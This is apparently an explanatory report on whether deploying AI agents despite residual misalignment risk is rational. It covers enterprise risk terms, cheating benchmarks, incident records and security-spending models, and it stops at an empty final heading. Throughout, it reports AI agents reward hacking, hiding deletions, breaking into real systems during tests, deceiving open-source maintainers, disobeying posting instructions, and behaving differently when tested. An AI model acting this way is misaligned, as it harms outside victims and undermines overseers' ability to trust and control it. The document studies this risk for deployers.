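# When Is It Rational to Deploy an AI Agent Despite Residual Misalignment Risk?

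## What does a deployer accept when it accepts misalignment risk?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task of several steps with little or no human supervision. It consists of an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, and software (the "harness") that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system works as a loop. The model plans a step, the harness turns the plan into an action, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. For example, an agent can send a refund email and issue the refund, whereas a chatbot can draft the email for a clerk to check.

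Companies already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. A deployer is an organisation that uses an agent in its own operations or products, as distinct from the developer, which trains the underlying model. Every deployer takes some chance that the agent will do something nobody asked for. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks from agents are growing rapidly and are also a leading bottleneck to their adoption. Whether it makes sense to deploy an agent despite this risk depends on exactly what the deployer is accepting.

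### Four sources of loss

Agents cause losses in at least four ways, and only one of them is misalignment.

The most familiar risk is honest error. Language models tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible but made-up details, so an agent answering a customer may quote a returns policy that does not exist.

People can also misuse an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives the example of an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

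An attacker can hijack an agent without an insider's help by planting instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a phishing email might tell an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

Misalignment is a model's tendency to act in ways that its developer or deployer did not intend and would reject, when neither an attacker nor a lack of skill is the cause. The agencies give the example of an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime, which turns off security updates because they require reboots. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates adversarial attacks and deliberately planted backdoors from uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives.

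Definitions of misalignment vary in how much they require. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by the security association ASIS International, speak of goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that the various definitions share the idea of goals or behaviour that people did not intend or do not want. It cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, when keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored the chests. By that standard, every agent may well be misaligned to some degree. The same paper argues that misalignment supports fears of human disempowerment only if it is of a much stronger kind, in which agents give far too little weight to some forms of disempowerment. It calls this condition "catastrophic underweighting". A deployer that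 accepts misalignment risk is almost certainly accepting the mild kind, but it is much harder to know how much of the strong kind it is also accepting.

The four categories overlap. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include misreading an ambiguous instruction under goal misalignment, but it can as easily be called honest error. A rough test is to call it error if the agent failed at its assigned task and misalignment if it succeeded at the wrong task.

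Even the rough test may be hard to apply after an incident. Suppose a firm discovers that its firewall logs are missing. The agent may have mistaken them for temporary files, followed an instruction from an insider or from text in a support ticket, or deleted them to meet a target for free disk space because they were the largest files. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain why an investigator may never find out which of these happened. Agents delegate to other agents, logs are fragmented, and the same prompt can produce a different action on the next run, so replaying the incident does not establish the cause. When an attacker works through a trusted agent, the audit log also looks legitimate.

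A firm's own count of its misalignment losses will therefore include some losses that had other causes and miss some that misalignment caused. The distinction still matters for choosing safeguards. Access rules can stop the insider and input filters can stop some planted instructions, but neither would have stopped the uptime agent, because its user was authorised and its input was clean.

### What remains after the safeguards

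The terms for deciding how much misalignment risk to accept come from enterprise risk management. The NIST report *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) defines inherent risk as the risk an organisation faces before management does anything specific about it, and residual risk as what remains after the response. For an agent that pays invoices, the inherent risk is what could happen if it could pay anyone any amount. The residual risk is what could still happen with a spending cap, a second approver and a monitor in place. The report also distinguishes the residual risk that management is aiming for from the actual residual risk, which may differ.

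How much residual risk is acceptable depends on the deployer's risk appetite and risk tolerance. Appetite is the broad amount and type of risk that senior leaders will accept in pursuit of their goals. Tolerance applies that appetite to a particular activity in more specific terms. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) gives paired examples. A retailer's appetite statement calls for minimal disruption to customer-facing websites, and its tolerance statement lets regional managers permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. A university accepts that up to 10% of student laptops will go missing, but only if it bars sensitive data from them. The laptop rule is the better model for an agent because it allows a limited rate of small losses only under a condition that prevents a worse one.

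NIST's glossary entry *Thresholds* defines thresholds as values that set decision points and trigger management action and escalation. For an AI agent, an acceptable-loss threshold is a limit, fixed in advance, on how likely and how large a loss may be before deployment must stop or change.

The four standard responses to a risk are to avoid it, transfer it, accept it or reduce it (NIST calls this last one mitigating). NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) works through invented examples of the first three, and Quinn and colleagues provide one for the fourth.

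| Response | What the organisation does | NIST's invented case | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Gives up the activity that creates the risk | A manufacturer keeps its control systems off every other network, facing a 37% chance of a $1,000,000 loss | Leave the task with people |
| Reduce | Makes the loss less likely or smaller | A firm spends $3.7 million on separating its networks and improving backups against ransomware | Narrow the agent's permissions, require approvals |
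| Transfer | Shares the cost with another party | A firm insures against a disaster that cuts its communications, a 10% chance of a $1,500,000 loss | Buy insurance, or negotiate an indemnity |
| Accept | Bears the risk and monitors it | A firm leaves a computer in an unattended reception area, with a 75% chance of losing $2,000 | Run the agent within tolerance and watch it |

The expected loss is the probability of each possible loss times its size, added up. It is $370,000 for the manufacturer, $150,000 for the insured firm and $1,500 for the computer. These figures alone don't determine what to do. The manufacturer avoids its risk without calculating, because its chief executive has no appetite for anything that could jeopardise customer trust. The insured firm pays a premium of $150,000 a year, which equals its average yearly loss if the 10% is a yearly chance. The insurance protects it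 from a large loss in a single year, but not from its customers' frustration.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) excludes risk transfer and acceptance from its definition of mitigation because neither reduces harm. It traces this choice to two families of international standards. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Insurance reduces the risk to an organisation's objectives but not the risk of harm to people. NIST's definitions belong to the ISO 31000 family, as does most of the advice companies follow when deciding whether to use an agent.

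### What a deployer can see and change

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines deployers to include organisations that use AI systems internally as well as those that provide them in products for customers. The definition therefore covers both a firm that buys access to a model and the developer that uses the same model internally, although the two have very different views of it.

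The buyer decides which files, accounts and tools the agent can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and when to switch the agent off. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners direct most of their advice on deployment and operation at buyers. This advice includes starting with little access and widening it in phases, isolating high-risk agents, and denying agents write access to logs. The buyer can also record the agent's inputs, outputs and tool use, but it cannot inspect the training that produced the model's tendencies or any test results that the developer keeps to itself. In January 2026, NIST was still asking the industry what documentation or data developers might pass downstream to help with this problem.

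A developer that deploys its own model has all the buyer's controls and can also change the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners assign developers the tasks of testing for specification gaming (meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose), training agents in simulated environments, and evaluating them at several levels of autonomy. A developer that uses the uptime agent in its own office can retrain it, while a buyer can restrict the agent, complain or change supplier.

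A firm that downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can obtain, falls between the two. It can keep the version fixed, examine the parameters and train the model further, but it does not receive a record of how the parameters were produced. The developer's knowledge is also limited. The agencies warn of behaviour that even a model's creators did not foresee, and Reid and colleagues write that the unreliabilities of language models are still scientifically difficult to characterise.

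So the buyer knows mostly second-hand how likely the model is to misbehave, but it has considerable control over how much damage misbehaviour can do. That control depends on restrictions that other software enforces. A written instruction not to delete records is much weaker than an account that lacks the right to delete them, because agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach an objective, as the agencies note. The buyer also has less control once its agent deals with agents that other organisations run. Reid and colleagues describe how control then passes to shared rules and, on the open internet, to public infrastructure that the deployer does not govern.

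### Why the risk is never zero

A deployer cannot test an agent built on present models until the risk is gone. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release about Bengio and colleagues' report, describes current risk management techniques as "fallible" and adds that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive quotes the six agencies' conclusion that, until methods and standards mature, "organisations should assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly".

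The only way to remove the risk from an agent is not to use it, and NIST advises counting the lost opportunity as a downside of that choice. The agencies do not go so far as to recommend avoiding agents entirely. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, although they note at the start of the same document that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

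A deployer that puts off deciding about a risk accepts it in the meantime. NIST does not count ignoring a risk as a fifth response, because ignoring it amounts to "passive acceptance". If a risk is above tolerance and nobody has the resources to treat it this quarter, the organisation has implicitly accepted it, and the manager responsible has in effect widened the tolerance for now. Similarly, a team that connects an agent to the customer database for a trial and never disconnects it has accepted a risk on behalf of the whole firm, possibly without anyone senior knowing. NIST says that many cyber security incidents became notorious because senior leaders did not know about the serious risks that lower levels of management were accepting.

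### Three kinds of harm

Which losses a deployer can sensibly accept depends more on whether anyone can recover from them than on which of the four sources they come from.

A deployer can recover from most losses by reversing the action, redoing the work or paying for the damage out of an ordinary budget. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, found that 90.5% of misalignment episodes resulted only in extra effort or lost trust. That figure depends heavily on programmers supervising the agents. In about 91% of the cases with a visible resolution, the programmer had to push back explicitly before the problem was fixed. According to the study, such constant review is unlikely to continue as agents work for longer in the background.

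Some losses are large enough to threaten the firm's survival. A $5 million loss that means a bad quarter for one company can make another insolvent. The agencies describe a scenario in which an attacker uses a procurement agent's broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. A misaligned agent would have the same access. Average returns are a poor guide to risks of this size, because a company that fails in the second year won't receive the gains expected over ten.

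The remaining kind is catastrophic or irreversible harm, which no later action, payment or repair can make good. A sent email is irreversible only in a trivial sense, because an apology or a settlement usually makes good the damage, whereas nothing can make good a death. NIST mentions possible future risks to critical infrastructure and to public safety, including through chemical and biological weapons. This kind of harm also includes loss of control, in which an AI system operates beyond anyone's control. ASIS International reports that regaining control could be expensive or impossible, and that experts range from calling the scenario implausible to thinking it likely enough to worry about. Much of this harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision to deploy.

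The same misaligned action can fall into any of the three categories, depending on where the deployer has put the agent. If an agent deletes a database that has a good backup, the firm loses an afternoon restoring it. Without a backup, a small company may go out of business. If the database holds a hospital's medication records and the staff do not notice the deletion in time, a patient may die.

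## How often do AI agents act against their instructions, and what has it cost?

The failure rates that researchers and developers published for AI agents in 2026 range from under 1% to over 90%. Both the models and the tests differ a great deal, and only a few of the figures describe ordinary work. Most losses that users report are small and recoverable. The most serious documented cases affected organisations that had never chosen to use the agent.

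### Rates in tests

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models, in December 2026. It includes a benchmark for reward hacking, or cheating to get a task marked as done instead of doing it properly. Gray Swan tests 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks, measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats, and averages the shares. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent told to free up space in a file store shared by several programming teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

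| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. These estimates are loose because Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario only five times. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates consistent with the results) is 1.2% to 7.8%. A buyer can be fairly sure that this model cheats less than Grok 4.7 in such scenarios, but much less sure that it cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

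The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on a harder kind of task, in which they try to break into simulated computer networks. It counts an action as cheating if the agent uses it as a shortcut to the goal and the action is either outside the task's scope or against the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

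In late July 2026, agents in one of these exercises took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models, and an agent took such action in 10 of them (8%). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity.

The rate averaged 8% but varied widely between models. Of the ten runs, nine were by Claude Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs) and one was by GPT-5.6 Sol (out of 35). The other five models had none in 44 runs combined. The nine failures were not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages on a public website that later agents found and used.

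### Why a test rate does not carry over to ordinary work

Testers who want to observe failures put the agent in situations where failure is likely, such as when a task has no honest solution or the check on the agent's work is easy to fool. These tests measure how likely the agent is to misbehave in those situations. To estimate the rate in ordinary work, a deployer would also have to know how often its own work produces such situations.

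Suppose a model cheats in 8% of tempting scenarios on a benchmark, and one task in 200 at an accounting firm is equally tempting. The model would then cheat on 0.04% of the firm's tasks, or four in 10,000. If half the tasks were tempting, it would cheat on 4%. A benchmark can measure the 8% but not the share of tempting tasks, which depends on the firm.

The rate for a single model can vary widely between exercises. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 21% of its runs in AISI's exercise. Its developer, Anthropic, later built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30% of the time. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack.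 This is the opinion of the company that sells the model, but it is consistent with the 80% result.

Instructions also change the rate. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the instructions against it became stricter, although stricter wording increased cheating for four models. Earlier audits had found much less cheating. According to Kouremetis, NIST found it in 0.3% of logs from the Cybench benchmark, whereas this study found it in 37.1% of successful runs under the baseline instructions. The different denominators explain little of the gap, because successful runs with cheating still made up about 15% of all baseline runs.

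Agents can become more likely to cheat when other agents around them cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still did. The cheating rate a deployer measures by testing one agent alone may therefore not apply to a team of agents.

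Tests can also make an agent look safer than it is. Anthropic's checks before release did not anticipate the behaviour that it later found in Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar surprises with a model that works unattended for long periods. Some models can also tell a test from real use. The rate in ordinary work may therefore be higher or lower than the rate in tests. Test rates are much more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, so a buyer has good reason to look at Gray Swan's table before choosing a supplier.

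### Rates in use

Developers have published far less about ordinary use. The most informative figures come from OpenAI, which monitors the coding agents that its staff use. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* reports that an AI monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs in the five months to March 2026. No run triggered the most severe alert. About 1,000 runs, or at most about one in 10,000, triggered a moderate alert, and many of those came from deliberate tests.

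Milder misbehaviour is more common. AINews puts each of the most frequent types, including getting round restrictions and concealing uncertainty, at less than 1% of traffic. There could still be many small failures, since 1% of ten million runs is 100,000.

These figures are the closest available to a rate for ordinary work, but they describe software work by the staff of a leading AI company and cover only what the monitor noticed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic. Later counts may not be comparable with these. By October 2026, OpenAI had four layers of automated monitoring, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), so a rise in alerts could mean only that the company was catching more cases.

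After discovering that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for similar cases. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

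Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, which is reassuring about how often Anthropic's own precautions failed in this way. But the transcripts came largely from training and testing, and most of the agents in them probably had no way to reach an outside system, so the figure is not an estimate of what a customer's agent would do with access to the internet and a company's accounts.

### What the incidents cost

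The largest collection of cases is Reward Hacking in the Wild, a website that gathers public posts by people whose agents misbehaved. The site's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified reports, which an AI classifier sorted by severity. The classifier rated 40.7% as negligible and 38.1% as minor, meaning that the user could recover what was lost. It rated another 17.1% as significant, meaning that recovery took real effort or money, and 3.4% (121 reports) as severe, meaning that the harm was irreversible or critical.

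The reported share of severe incidents is probably too high for agents in general, because people are more likely to write about a deleted database than ten wasted minutes. The broad pattern agrees with the study of coding sessions, in which nine in ten misalignment episodes led only to wasted effort or lost trust.

The best-documented serious cases come from AI developers and government testers, often with the usual safeguards switched off.

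**The Medicare portal.** On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the sequence of events, based on documents the government released. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards usual in public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything.

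Services Australia's staff had to confirm and repair the weakness, with analysts working overnight, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access during internal training and evaluation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company also committed funding to improve cyber defences and create a local response task force. The repair could not undo the copying of the data, though as far as anyone has found, the lasting harm is to trust.

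All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, which had a similar name, and downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

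The victims had no part in the tests. Anthropic notified them, but copied data can't be recalled, and deleted records can be restored only if the victim has a backup. Anthropic says the open connection made the incidents possible, but it also blames the models, which tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and were reckless in pursuing the task. It also checked its commercial safeguards and found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A separate filter for autonomous actions would have blocked two of them. A buyer of the standard product therefore runs a smaller risk of this kind than the incidents alone suggest.

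**AISI's near miss.** The most serious of the 19 actions in AISI's exercise was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainers into approving it. A maintainer spotted the code and refused, but a less careful one could have passed it on to the project's users. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, but the institute had to stop its evaluations, isolate machines, trace those affected and help the code-hosting site GitHub clean up what the agent had left behind. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

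**OpenAI's long-running model.** Earlier in 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to this model. During an internal test, it published its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only to an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other researchers had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. The disclosure did no obvious damage, but it was irreversible, and closing the post would have been just as futile if the model had published a customer's data.

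OpenAI paused access after this and other incidents. It built new tests from the failures, retrained the model and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions rather than single actions, then restored limited access. OpenAI mainly lost staff time and the use of the model while access was paused. When it replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out.

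### What the record lacks

The biggest gap in the data is the total number of tasks. Reward Hacking in the Wild has 3,607 reports, but nobody knows how many tasks agents performed for the people who might have posted, so the failure rate could be one in a thousand or one in ten million. Where the total is known, as with OpenAI's coding runs, it covers only one company's own use.

Many cases also go unreported, often because nobody has noticed them. OpenAI reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs and had documented the June breach of the Medicare portal internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days later. Anthropic missed one of its four incidents when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts.

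Asking an agent whether it has misbehaved is little help. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not reliably admit to them, and called the behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also fail. One set that Anthropic tested would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A small firm without a security team is likely to miss more than these organisations did.

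Whether an incident becomes public depends heavily on the company responsible. OpenAI published six reports covering the previous six months alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme from September 2026. Sometimes the victim discloses an incident first. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were involved, according to Faisal. Businesses that buy agents have less reason to publish, because reporting a failure may alarm their customers. The public record is therefore most informative about a handful of AI developers that search their own logs and publish some of what they find.

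Information on financial losses is the scarcest. Reward Hacking in the Wild grades harm in words. AISI doesn't estimate the cost of staff time or interrupted work, and neither does OpenAI in its account of the long-running model. Better figures would have to come from victims' accounts or insurers' claims. Until then, these cases can show deployers what kinds of loss to expect, but deployers have to estimate the amounts from their own systems, contracts and customers.

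## When does deploying with known risk beat not deploying?

As a basic rule, deploying an agent is rational if the benefit exceeds the expected loss plus the cost of safeguards, and if no available alternative does better. To calculate the expected loss, the deployer has to estimate how often the agent will fail and how much damage the failures will do. The alternatives matter because when a company decides against an agent, people or more limited software usually do the work instead.

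### A worked example

Suppose a company manages computer systems for other businesses. Its operations agent does 100,000 tasks a year, such as installing updates, resetting accounts and restoring backups. The agent yields $3 million a year after the cost of the model and existing safeguards.

About once in 20,000 tasks, the agent causes a recoverable failure, such as taking a customer's systems offline for a morning. Each one costs $60,000. About once in 10 million tasks, it causes a severe failure, such as destroying the data of hundreds of customers and their backups. Each of these does $350 million of harm. The company can lose at most its $50 million of assets, so other people bear the remaining $300 million.

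| Failure | Number a year | Cost to the company of each | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 5 | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Severe | 0.01 | $50 million | $500,000 |
| Total | | | $800,000 |

The benefit exceeds the expected loss by $2.2 million a year, so the company should deploy unless an alternative is worth more than that.

The rate of severe failures is the least reliable estimate here. At one per century, the company will probably never observe one, and analysts who simulate thousands of possible years still have to assume a rate. But the company can calculate how high the rate would have to be to change the decision. After recoverable losses, it has $2.7 million a year left to cover severe failures. Dividing this by the $50 million lost in each one gives a break-even rate of 0.054 a year, or 5.4 per 10 million tasks. The company therefore only needs to know that the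 true rate is below this figure, which is about five times its estimate.

The same method gives a break-even rate for recoverable failures of about 42 a year, or one in 2,400 tasks. The company expects only five a year, so it would notice within months if the agent were that unreliable. It could easily miss a break-even rate of severe failures, because it would still have a 58% chance of going ten years without one.

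### What the alternatives are worth

Human staff fail too, sometimes deliberately. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people enriching themselves at their employer's expense. The median loss was $104,000, but a few enormous cases raised the average to $1,457,000. The typical fraud ran for 12 months before detection. Investigators chose which cases to report, so the data can't be used to estimate how often fraud happens per employee or per task, or be compared directly with an agent's failure rate. Still, these cases are a good reason not to assume that human staff have an expected loss of zero.

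In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) compared agents and people more directly. They gave each agent a job for a day in a simulated organisation, with other AI models playing its colleagues, and had 54 professionals do the same workdays. On tasks they graded the same way for both, the average agent's pass rate on technical checks was 26 percentage points higher than the professionals'. On checks of discretion, such as keeping a confidence, it was one point higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The conditions favoured the agents, because the people were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time.

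The best agent solved 84.0% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 50.0% in all three. In half of the tasks it solved inconsistently, a failed attempt included a forbidden action, such as offering an advertiser airtime before the sales manager had agreed. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, so these rates probably overstate failure in everyday work. Still, the 50.0% is more relevant to a deployer than the 84.0%, because a later success doesn't undo an unauthorized offer.

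Another alternative is a narrower agent or simpler software. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) recommends that a team explain in writing, before it designs an agent, why simpler software would not be enough. The team should also set a measurable threshold at which the agent's advantage would justify the added complexity, because otherwise no result could show that choosing an agent was a mistake.

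Suppose the operations company could buy an agent that cannot access backups or delete data. It would do only 80,000 of the tasks and yield $2.4 million, with four recoverable failures a year and no severe ones. Suppose also that human staff would yield $1.4 million after wages and lose $200,000 a year to mistakes and fraud.

| Option | Yield a year | Expected loss a year | Net value a year | Severe-failure rate above which it beats the operations agent |
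|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations agent | $3 million | $800,000 | $2.2 million | |
| Narrower agent | $2.4 million | $240,000 | $2.16 million | 0.0108 a year |
| Human staff | $1.4 million | $200,000 | $1.2 million | 0.030 a year |
| Leave the work undone | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0.054 a year |

The operations agent is still a better choice than the narrower one, but only by $40,000 a year, and it no longer has a large margin for error. If the true rate of severe failures is 1.1 in 10 million tasks rather than 1, the narrower agent is better, and no company could tell those two rates apart.

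It is less clear how much safer a narrower agent would be in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and finds every kind at both higher and lower levels of autonomy. The level of autonomy affected the form of each failure, how far it reached and whether anyone could undo it. This suggests that a narrower agent will not necessarily fail less often, but its failures may do less damage, which matters more than their frequency when losses could be severe.

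A more capable AI system can be a reason to deploy less widely. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. Better AI is more productive, but the company also gives it wider access, so a breach does more damage. With a loss severity of 4 and an organisational readiness of 6, in the model's abstract units, the most profitable scale of deployment under Choi's formula falls from 4 to 3 as capability rises from 1 to 4, and returns to 4 only when capability reaches 9. The result depends on the assumption that more capable systems get more access, which Choi does not claim holds for every company. A company can avoid the problem by giving each agent only the access its task requires.

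A company can also keep the agent and have people review part of its work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target. It tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The cost of review depends on how well the company can pick out the wrong answers and send them to a person, which an accuracy score does not measure.

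### How much to spend on safeguards

A company that decides to deploy must still decide how much more to spend on safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues list proportionality as a key principle of risk management, which here means that the effort should match the expected loss it prevents. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) is the best-known attempt to make this exact.

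In their model, v is the probability that an attack on a company's information succeeds, and L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. The expected loss is therefore v × L. If the company spends a further z dollars on security, the probability of success falls from v to S(z, v). The net benefit of the spending is:

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that security spending has diminishing returns, so a company should keep spending until the next dollar reduces expected loss by one dollar. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) frames the decision as whether another $1 million of spending will reduce the expected loss by more than $1 million.

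For the operations company, suppose that spending z dollars on new safeguards reduces the expected loss from $800,000 to $800,000 ÷ (1 + z/200,000), one of the forms Gordon and Loeb study. The first $200,000 halves the expected loss to $400,000. Another $200,000 would reduce it to about $267,000, saving only $133,000. The best amount to spend is $200,000, or 25% of the original expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb's most famous result is that, for two broad families of formula, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. In one of these families, each extra dollar removes the same fraction k of the remaining loss, so spending z dollars reduces an expected loss E to E × e^(−kz). The best amount is z = ln(kE)/k, where the next dollar saves exactly one dollar. As a share of E, this is ln(kE)/(kE), which has the form ln(x)/x and so is never greater than 1/e, or about 0.37.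 For an expected loss of $800,000, the ceiling is about $294,000.

This figure is an upper limit on spending, not a recommended amount, and it depends on several assumptions. One is that new safeguards have no fixed costs. A $500,000 monitoring system that prevents 90% of an $800,000 expected loss saves $720,000, so it is worth buying even though it costs 62.5% of the expected loss. Even without fixed costs, the limit does not always hold. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs cases that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's general conditions and in which the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, the best amount can approach 100%.

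Gordon and Loeb also treat the threat as fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who responds to the defences, and finds that a defender can rationally spend as much as the entire potential loss. This matters most for hijacked agents, but a misaligned agent that looks for ways round a restriction may have a similar effect.

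In the original model, the company also chooses its spending only once, but real attacks come in clusters. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) found that a company does better if it adjusts its spending as attacks arrive. Agent failures can cluster too. In the British government's hacking exercise, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

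The evidence for the model is mostly mathematical. In ActiveCyber's interview *Learn the fundamentals of the Gordon Loeb cyber investment model*, Gordon said he and his colleagues had validated it with a simple simulation. A test in a real organisation would need many repeated trials.

The model's most important limit for AI agents is the size of the loss. Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend it for potentially catastrophic losses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the same mathematical form to study spending on safer AI models, and likewise covers only lower-impact errors. A severe failure would take everything the operations company owns, so the model properly applies only to the company's $300,000 of recoverable losses. The ceiling on spending to prevent those losses is about $110,000, but the model can't be used reliably to set one for unrecoverable losses.

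Tsoy's analysis also suggests that buyers shouldn't leave safeguards to their supplier. A developer may invest too little in safety because its customers get part of the benefit without fully paying for it.

### How risk aversion changes the answer

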